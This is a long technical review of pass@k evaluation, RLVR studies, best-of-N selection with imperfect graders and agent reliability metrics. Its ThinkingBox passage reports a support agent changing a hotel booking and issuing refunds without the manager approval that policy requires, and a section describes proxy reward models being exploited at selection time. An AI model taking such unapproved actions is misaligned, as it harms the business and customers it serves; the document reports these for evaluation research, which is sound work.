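Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mostly tested models that other groups had trained and released. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions of each trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They sampled 128 or 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. They also tested two coding models and a model that solves maths problems that include pictures.

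The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the models they started from caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for high scores on the AIME 2024 contest, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at k = 1 but fell behind them at larger k.

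The curves extend to k = n, where there is only one possible subset of samples, so the unbiased estimator has nothing to average over. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer can change the score at k = n by 3.3 percentage points. The exact k at which the curves cross on any one benchmark is therefore uncertain, and the argument depends on how often the pattern recurs.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. The scores are percentages.

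| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained models show little sign of lost coverage. The GRPO model is slightly behind the base model on Omni-MATH and slightly ahead on MATH500. Five other RLVR algorithms gave similar results, and all six scored above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. The paper's summary says that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark, which overstates the results in its tables.

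The 5.2-point loss after 450 steps is harder to attribute to chance. The trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems. Even if 150 problems had changed from solved to unsolved or back by chance, the typical net change would be only about 12. But the result comes from a single training run, so it can't show how much the loss varies between runs.

Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 during training raised pass@128, although the base model still scored higher. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. This is surprising, since one might expect the penalty to preserve the base model's coverage.

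On the same test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating long solutions from a much stronger model, scored higher than its base model at every k. So base models don't automatically do better on pass@k.

### Temperature and sound reasoning

Yue and colleagues tested whether too low a temperature explained the trained models' results at large k. They kept the base model at T = 0.6 and raised the trained model's temperature until its answers had about the same entropy, a measure of unpredictability, as the base model's. On AMC23, another maths contest, this took a temperature of 0.9 and roughly doubled the trained model's entropy, from 0.22 to 0.47.

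The extra variety raised the trained model's pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Equal entropy does not guarantee that each model is at its best temperature for each k, but the trained model's scores changed little across the temperatures tested, so a better setting would probably not have closed the gap.

A base model might also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To see whether this explained the crossover, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and counted the problems with at least one sound chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer).

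| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after removing easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual maths | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The AIME row leaves out one base-model solution judged ambiguous. These counts suggest that lucky answers do not explain the whole crossover. However, the AIME sample is tiny, and GSM8K covers only school maths.

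Judging reasoning by reading solutions is also less reliable than it sounds. The paper presents two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning on hard AIME problems. In one of them, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict grader would reject the solution for its arithmetic errors.

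### From a crossover to "no new ability"

Yue and colleagues infer that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Yue told The Decoder, a technology news site, that RLVR "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve".

A crossover can't establish this by itself, because a trained model with the lower pass@k has lost more coverage than it has gained but may still have gained some. For example, a model that loses ten problems and newly solves six has the same net loss as a model that loses four and gains none.

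The paper's lists of solved problems are more informative than its averages. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, both models solved 19, the starting checkpoint alone solved another four, and the trained model alone solved one, number 430. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues say more carefully that there are "very few" problems that only the trained model can solve.

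Problem 430 doesn't prove that training created an ability either. The starting checkpoint never solved it in the pool, but that does not mean its success rate p is zero. If we rule out only those values of p that would make n failures in a row less than 5% likely, what remains is

$$p \le 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero successes in 128 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, and zero in 1,024 with up to 0.29%. If training raised that last rate to 50%, the model would be about 170 times as likely to solve the problem, yet it would only have amplified something the base model could already do.

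This difficulty gets worse when researchers select problems because the base model failed on them. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues built *MATH-Beyond* (2025) this way, after finding that base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts. The benchmark contains 181 problems that at least one base model failed to solve in that many attempts, including 41 that every base model they tried failed to solve.

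These problems leave much more room to detect new abilities, but the base model will have failed some of them through bad luck. If its success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once in a second run of 1,024 without any training. A fair test should therefore sample the base model again and count how many "unsolved" problems it now solves.

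With plain sampling, a base model has some chance of producing any finite text, because the rule that turns its raw scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability. The claim that it cannot produce a solution is therefore almost always false if taken literally. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. But sampling settings can reduce a solution's probability to zero. They used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest, so a solution that needs a discarded token cannot appear.

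It is therefore useful to ask whether the base model can find a solution within a stated number of attempts and with stated settings. Whether the trained model has a "new ability" then depends partly on that number. A problem that takes the base model 5,000 attempts is out of reach for a student using a chatbot, but perhaps not for a company that can run a program to check every answer.

As further evidence that the solutions already exist in the base model, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If $q_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token number t of a T-token answer, after reading the problem and all the earlier tokens, the perplexity is

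$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{q_t}\right)^{1/T}$$

One study sampled 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its trained version on two AIME problems. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own answers.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can hide a single unlikely token that the solution depends on. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on an idea that enters at one token, to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token multiplies the perplexity by the 500th root of a million, which raises it by only 2.8%, although the base model would hardly ever write the solution. Low perplexity shows that the trained model writes much as the base model does, but not that the base model would find the same solutions.

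A flat pass@k can also mislead when random guessing already scores high. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of whether models can detect mock politeness, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model's most likely answer by 4 to 5 points, while pass@8 barely moved, from 93.1% to 93.5%. The paper takes this as support for Yue and colleagues' view. But random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@8 of 90%, so the score had little room to rise even if the model had gained a new ability.

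### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k gives base models too much credit. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an answer only if the result and the chain of thought are correct. It uses the usual unbiased estimator with a stricter grader.

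A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each solution several times. Wen and colleagues reported the results under three rules for accepting a solution, which required at least one, most, or all of its judgements to be favourable.

The researchers compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, for k up to 1,024. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. On MATH-500 and AMC23 the advantage was less clear, since the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva there was no improvement, which they attribute to its physics questions and free-form answers, both unlike the training data.

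Grading mistakes could distort the comparison in either direction. If the grader wrongly accepted 5% of flawed solutions, a base model that produced 50 flawed solutions with the correct final answer to a problem would get credit for it 92% of the time. Such errors favour the base model, so they can't explain the trained model's lead. The lead could be explained if the grader wrongly rejected the base model's few sound solutions, perhaps because they were shorter or less tidy. The researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but they tested only one main pair of models.

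The stricter metric may also have moved the crossover beyond the range of the test. Suppose the base model gets a problem right 1% of the time, and its reasoning is sound in only one in ten of those correct answers. Its success rate under CoT-pass@k is 0.1%, so it needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same score. A crossover at k = 300 under the ordinary metric might move to near k = 3,000. The result weakens the claim that the base model already reasons as well as the trained one within 1,024 attempts, but it doesn't show that RLVR created new reasoning.

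Wen and colleagues also explain why training that rewards only the final answer should improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound chain of thought leads to a correct answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and q the share of chains that are sound. With large groups, the average GRPO weight is

$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for sound chains and } \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for flawed ones,}$$

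where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, GRPO favours sound reasoning on average.

GRPO can favor sound chains on average while still reinforcing flawed ones. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and q = 0.1, sound chains get an average weight of 1.42 and flawed ones −0.16. Yet two-thirds of the correct answers come from flawed chains, and GRPO reinforces each of those as strongly as a correct answer with sound reasoning. This is consistent with the researchers' repeat of the DAPO training, in which sound reasoning became more common from the earliest steps, but many correct answers to the easier training problems still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps. If q = 0, there are no sound chains to reinforce, so the theorem is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR amplifies what is already in the starting model.

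### Longer training and help from a teacher

Another reply is that most RLVR experiments stop too early. Wen and colleagues describe the results of ProRL, which trained for much longer, as mixed: its researchers found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues cite clearer support from AceReason-Nemotron, which reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024 and a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench. In the Omni-MATH runs, by contrast, going from 150 to 450 steps on the same 2,000 problems lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, so extra steps alone evidently don't help.

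Sun, Cao and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach new algorithms and concluded that it can, "but only when trained wisely". One obstacle is that every answer in a group usually fails on the hardest problems, which leaves GRPO with no signal from them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this with a three-step cycle, which they ran three times on each model. First they sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. Next they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. Then they ran GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

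The table gives pass@256 in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 for all five models, by 9.8 points on average. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but the individual results range from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 14, so ordinary RLVR does not always reduce pass@256. The averages are somewhat noisy, because each contest has only 30 problems and one AIME problem moves a model's average by 1.1 points.

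The problem counts are stronger evidence. The curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts before training. The totals imply that they also failed on 38 problems that the original models had solved. If these changes were only resampling luck, we would expect the numbers of gains and losses to be much closer.

Some of the numbers need checking. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the problem count lists 86. Excluding that model, the curriculum solved 173 of 452 unsolved cases and lost 33, so the overall pattern remains. The paper also gives two pass@1 scores for the curriculum version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9 and 46.1.

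A larger doubt is that part of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's improvement may come from learning to work within the test settings. Before further training, the model solved only five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts here, although Wen and colleagues trusted it to grade AIME solutions. The settings probably lowered its score, perhaps by cutting off long answers.

The results also don't show that reinforcement learning alone adds new abilities. Each model's training included between 60 and 103 worked solutions from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can expand coverage. Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the original models and with ordinary RLVR. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned on the same solutions without GRPO would show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

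### Which problems improve

An unchanged average can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates problems by difficulty for two small Qwen models (1.5 and 3 billion parameters). RLVR improved accuracy on the easier problems and reduced it on the hardest ones, which the paper attributes to the way GRPO updates the model. This pattern would produce the crossover that Yue and colleagues found.

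*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) offers a way to account for any change in single-answer accuracy. It sorts test problems by what the model could do before training. Let G be the problems that the model's likeliest answer got right, S those that this answer got wrong but at least one of K sampled answers got right, and U those that neither solved. If $p_G$, $p_S$ and $p_U$ are their shares of the test, then

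$$\text{change in accuracy} = p_S\kappa_S + p_U\kappa_U - p_G\rho_G$$

where $\kappa_S$ and $\kappa_U$ are the fractions of S and U that the trained model now gets right, and $\rho_G$ is the fraction of G that it now gets wrong.

For example, suppose the shares are 50% for G, 30% for S and 20% for U. If training fixes 40% of S and 5% of U but breaks 6% of G, accuracy rises by 12 + 1 − 3 = 10 points. Nearly all of this gain comes from problems the model could already solve by repeated sampling, which the 10-point total alone doesn't show. Fixing problems in S can add at most 30 points.

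The term for U is the relevant one in the dispute, and it can't be determined from pass@1 alone. Even a large value would need careful interpretation, because U depends on K. The model may fail a problem in eight attempts but solve it once in twenty.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes the distribution of a model's outputs but does not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports the view that, at least for arithmetic, training mostly changes which answers a model tends to give.

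### Model sizes

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues extend the range to 72 billion and add a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from Mistral. They describe it as close to the frontier in mid-2025 and trained purely with RLVR, and report that their conclusion held there too.

Commercial reasoning models are harder to interpret because their developers often combine reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper suggests a cleaner comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3 using only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 is unsuitable because its training also included fine-tuning, so if it solved a problem that V3 did not, the fine-tuning examples might be the reason.

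## Tests with real selectors and imperfect graders

Most of the best-of-k scores reported so far assume oracle selection. Many real systems have to select an answer with a weaker method, such as a vote among the answers or a reward model. The grader may also make mistakes.

### How much of the gain a selector keeps

In the Codex-S experiment by Chen and colleagues, using an oracle to choose among 100 programs raised the score 39.8 points above the single-sample score. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token raised it by only 6.8 points, about a sixth as much. Choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because every extra token lowers the total, which favours short programs.

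In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues tested a trained selector with human judges. They trained GPT-3 to imitate people answering questions with a web browser, and trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then used the reward model as the reward for reinforcement learning and, separately, to pick the best of 64 answers from the imitation model. Judges preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the reinforcement-learning model to one from the imitation model 58% of the time.

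The researchers also compared the two models using the same selector. People slightly preferred the reinforcement-learning model when each model gave one answer, but not when the reward model chose from several answers by each. So a lead at k = 1 can disappear at larger k even with a real selector and human judges. Nakano and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied. The reward model may also have scored the two models' answers unequally, because it was trained mainly on the imitation model's answers.

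When answers are short, as in mathematics, a system can submit the most common answer among its k samples. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows that the accuracy of this vote levels off near 43% on the MATH benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although the samples include a correct answer for 98% of the problems. As k grows, the vote converges to the answer the model gives most often for each problem, so more samples help only when that answer is correct.

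*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem and found many problems where the correct answer appears only rarely. Base models lead RLVR-trained models at large k because of problems like these, but a vote over the samples usually picks a wrong answer on them. A correct answer that appears in 5% of attempts wins the vote only if the wrong answers are widely scattered.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

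Unit tests and yes-or-no judges accept or reject each answer. Suppose such a checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The system submits one accepted answer at random, or nothing if the checker rejects all k. If each answer is correct with probability p, the checker accepts an answer with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and Iyengar proves that the system succeeds with probability

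$$\frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

The first factor is the chance that an accepted answer is correct, which does not depend on k. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as k grows. Their product therefore approaches the first factor but never exceeds it.

This ceiling can remove a crossover. Suppose a base model solves each problem with probability 0.05, while its trained version solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest. With an oracle, the base model overtakes the trained one at k = 14. The table shows the success rates with a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

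| Wrong answers accepted | Base model, k = 10 | Base model, k = 100 | Trained model, k = 10 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

At k = 100, the base model's lead of 49 points shrinks to 34 with the better checker and becomes a deficit of 15 with the worse one. If the checker accepts more than about 5% of wrong answers, the base model never catches up. When correct answers are rare, the checker must be very accurate, because there are many wrong answers it could accept for each correct one.

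When the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, the base model's ceiling of 0.34 is also below the 0.45 that the trained model gets with a single answer. Using HumanEval and MBPP, whose tests miss some errors, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) also concludes that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match the single-answer accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

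They also find that the best number of attempts is often below ten when a wrong submission does harm. For example, suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.5 and never solves the others, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. If a correct submission scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the average score is 0.21 at k = 1, peaks at 0.34 at k = 4 and is negative by k = 100. The first few attempts solve most of the solvable problems, and further attempts mainly add wrong submissions on the others.

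Asking more judges may not help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it multiplies acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of correct ones. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each judge accepts a correct answer 95% of the time. Suppose also that 40% of the wrong answers fool each judge 70% of the time, and the rest fool nobody. One judge then gives a ceiling of 77.2%, and a majority of three gives 76.0%. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for a lower ceiling on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

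The best choice of model therefore depends on the checker as well as on k. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates the error rates from a small labelled sample, then chooses models and divides the budget between answers and checks. On new tasks it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

### When a larger k lowers quality

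Unlike the accept-or-reject system above, a system that submits the answer with the highest reward-model score can become less likely to succeed as k grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

With two answers, the choice matters only when one is correct and the other is wrong. If the correct one scores higher with probability q, the change in accuracy from k = 1 to k = 2 is

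$$p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

so a second answer helps whenever q is above one half. At large k, only the extremes count. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers follow one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The highest of n normal scores is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point:

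$$n^* = e^{d^2/2}, \quad \text{where } d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

This is the same kind of crossover as between two training methods with normally distributed rewards. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the turning point is about 7. Reducing the larger standard deviation to 1.25 moves it to about 3,000. The approximation is crude for small n. In the first case, the expected maxima of two groups of equal size meet at about 27 answers per group. Yano and colleagues use the formula to decide when to stop sampling, but never stop before 32 answers.

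Reward models that rank highly on a public benchmark scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy rose more slowly with k than under oracle selection, and in some settings it levelled off or fell.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a more general result. Their bound on the quality lost to imperfect selection has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of answers, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the model's own answers. This second part reflects rare answers that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets full marks. This hardly affects the reward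 model's average error. Such an answer appears in only 1% of groups of ten but in 63% of groups of 1,000, and whenever it appears, it at least ties for the highest score.

Their experiments show how much the effect of sampling many answers depends on the selector. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percent, when a reward model picks from 8,192 answers by the small model Phi-3-Mini, compared with using a single answer.

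| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +21.7 |

Every row uses answers from the same model, so the oracle best-of-k score is the same throughout. With the weakest selector, accuracy on school maths problems is still lower than with a single answer. No reward model is best everywhere, and on MATH Llama-RM gains almost twice as much as ArmoRM.

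*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests chat replies, for which no program can supply a true score. The researchers instead treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as true and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. Each proxy then selected from up to 12,600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold score of the selected reply could fall as the number of replies grew, even when the proxy's training labels were accurate. The decline was more pronounced when the labels contained errors or the proxy had less training data.

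Despite these results, choosing by reward model can still be a good method at moderate k. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one, and proves that best-of-N is optimal on this measure if N is well chosen. Too large an N still does harm, and the paper proposes a variant that avoids this by penalising answers that are unlikely under the original model.

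The direct way to compare training methods is to rank each method's pool with the intended selector and average the true rewards with the proxy-ranked estimator. The main best-of-k comparisons of VPO and PKPO used oracle selection, so they do not show whether those leads would hold with an imperfect selector. The chat comparison between VPO and GRPO is further limited because ArmoRM both picked and scored the replies. Its best-of-50 scores are ArmoRM's ratings, which may differ from readers' judgments.

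### Scores from a noisy grader

Some graders, such as language-model judges that sample their output, give different scores to the same answer. The answer with the highest score then tends to be one that the grader happened to overrate. Suppose two answers both have a true quality of 0.5, and the judge gives each 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The higher score is 0.7 three times out of four, so it averages 0.6. An unbiased best-of-2 estimate also averages 0.6, which is the correct expected value of the higher score, but the selected answer's true quality is always 0.5.

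The error grows with k. If equally good answers get scores with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2, the highest score overstates the winner's quality by 0.31 on average at k = 10 and by 0.50 at k = 100. The error can also reverse a ranking. For example, a method whose answers are truly worth 0.6 and always score 0.6 is better than the method with the two-valued scores above, but at k = 3 it appears worse because the other method's best score averages 0.65.

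The simplest remedy is to grade the winner once more and report only the new score. In the first example, that score averages 0.5, as it should. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study what to do when each answer already has K independent scores and no new ones are available. Their method chooses the winner with K − 1 of the scores, evaluates it with the remaining one, and repeats this until each score has served as the evaluator. Take two answers with two scores each:

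| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A has the highest first score, and its second score is 0.3. B has the highest second score, and its first score is 0.5. The holdout estimate is the average of 0.3 and 0.5, which is 0.4. Averaging the highest first score and the highest second score instead gives 0.65. For pools larger than k, the method applies the usual subset weights within each split.

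Holdout estimates the quality of an answer chosen with K − 1 scores. Shah and Li prove that no formula based only on the K existing scores can give an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses all K. Their proof resembles the one that rules out an unbiased estimate of pass@k from fewer than k answers. It shows that the winner's expected quality is a polynomial of higher degree than K scores can produce. One new score for the winner makes an unbiased estimate possible.

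Avoiding bias also adds variance. With normally distributed noise, the worst-case mean squared error of any unbiased method shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{K}$, while biased methods can achieve $1/K$. In one simulation of a single prompt with eight answers and 16 scores each, holdout had a mean squared error of 0.118, compared with 0.063 for reporting the winner's average score. Over a large benchmark, holdout becomes more attractive because its extra variance averages out, while the bias from reporting the winner's average remains.

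The method also assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent. When Shah and Li gave each answer's scores a correlation of 0.4, with a noise level of 0.4, holdout overstated the result by 0.135. All their tests use synthetic scores. Iyengar found that the same wrong answers fool most judges, which suggests that real errors are often shared. Regrading by the same judge would not reveal these shared errors.

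### Lucky guesses

A grader that checks only the final answer also accepts correct guesses. On a question with four options, random guessing has a pass@k of $1-0.75^k$, which is 25% at k = 1, 68% at k = 4 and 99% at k = 16. A model that always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong scores 70% at every k, so the random guesser overtakes it at k = 5.

One possible correction subtracts the guesser's score and rescales, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. At k = 16 the guesser is only one percentage point below a perfect score, so rescaling multiplies any noise in the estimate by 100, which makes the method useful only at small k.

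We could also count a question as solved only if the model's success rate on it exceeds a threshold. If we require at least eight correct answers out of 16, a random guesser passes only 2.7% of questions. But the threshold also removes the rare successes that large-k scores are meant to detect, so a model that finds a difficult proof once in 20 attempts gets no credit. No finite pool of samples can give an unbiased estimate of the share of questions above a threshold, because the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in the success rate, and a step from 0 to 1 is not a polynomial.

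Checking the reasoning, as Wen and colleagues do with CoT-pass@k, still counts rare successes but adds the judge's errors. Where the task allows, it is simpler to remove the options and ask for a written answer. This makes lucky guesses less likely, but they can still occur when there are few possible answers, as with small whole numbers.

### When every attempt has to succeed

Best-of-k selection assumes that failed attempts do no harm, which is often untrue for agents (models that act through software). Kundu and Milletarì (2026), in *ThinkingBox*, describe a traveller who asks a support agent to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval and refunded money. A company can't run the agent 20 times on a real booking and keep the best result, because the first bad attempt would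 already have changed its records.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents the benchmark behind this example. The benchmark has 507 business tasks, and after each attempt it checks the state of the database and what the agent told the user. The paper tests 18 models with 20 attempts per task and reports pass@1, the share of tasks solved at least once, and the share solved every time, which estimates the all-k score (the chance that k attempts all succeed).

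Microsoft also trained Qwen3.8-27B with 50 steps of GRPO, using the database check as the reward. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, gives the counts behind the following percentages.

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Solved at least once in 20 attempts | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Solved in all 20 attempts | 7.5% | 21.1% |

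The trained model leads on the first and third scores, and the starting checkpoint leads on the second. The starting checkpoint's lead is only seven tasks, which could easily be chance, but the trained model's lead on the third score is 69 tasks. Training thus made the agent much more dependable without increasing the number of tasks it could sometimes do. The starting checkpoint had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on each of the 187 training tasks, which may have favoured this outcome. PyTorchKR also notes that the project's blog post and code repository conflict on how far the result generalises. The blog post describes the benchmark as different in kind from the training tasks, while the repository describes both as covering the same types of work.

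For two models with the same pass@1, having similar success rates across tasks raises the best-of-k score and lowers the all-k score. A model that solves every task half the time has a best-of-10 score of 0.999 and an all-10 score of 0.001. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 0.5 on both.

The single-sample score is not necessarily a compromise between the other two. Suppose model X solves three tasks with probabilities 0.02, 0.9 and 0.9, and model Y solves them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 1.

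| Model | Single-sample | Best-of-10 | All-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.607 | 0.728 | 0.232 |
| Y | 0.533 | 0.981 | 0.333 |

X is better for someone who runs each task once, but Y is better for someone who can pick the best of ten attempts or who needs ten successes in a row. Y's lowest success rate on any task is higher than X's, which helps its best-of-k score, and its highest success rate is also higher, which helps its all-k score.

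Kundu and Milletarì likewise report that their models rank differently by average success than by repeatable success. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds a substantial gap between pass@k and the all-k score for every agent it tested. It also finds that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while overall reliability improved only slightly.

A perfect record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent that fails 3% of the time has a 54% chance of completing 20 attempts without a failure. At the 95% confidence level, 20 straight successes rule out only failure rates above about 14%. A company that plans to run a task thousands of times needs a much larger pool of attempts, or a way to catch the failures.

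### The best run presented as typical

To report a best-of-k score honestly, a developer must state k and how the system chose among the attempts. Readers can then decide whether they can run k attempts and have an equally good selector. The same score is misleading if the developer makes many attempts, publishes the best, and lets readers assume it is typical.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents that some companies could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best-scoring one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which also submits models to the site, but they support their argument with simulations and with private submissions of their own.

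The effect is the same as with a noisy grader. If 27 equally good versions get ratings with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Selecting a version is legitimate if users get that version, and part of its lead may be real. The inflated part disappears if the site rates the chosen version again with new votes. Singh and colleagues instead recommend publishing the result of every submission and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Readers could then see how many versions a company tried before getting the winning score, which new votes alone would not show.
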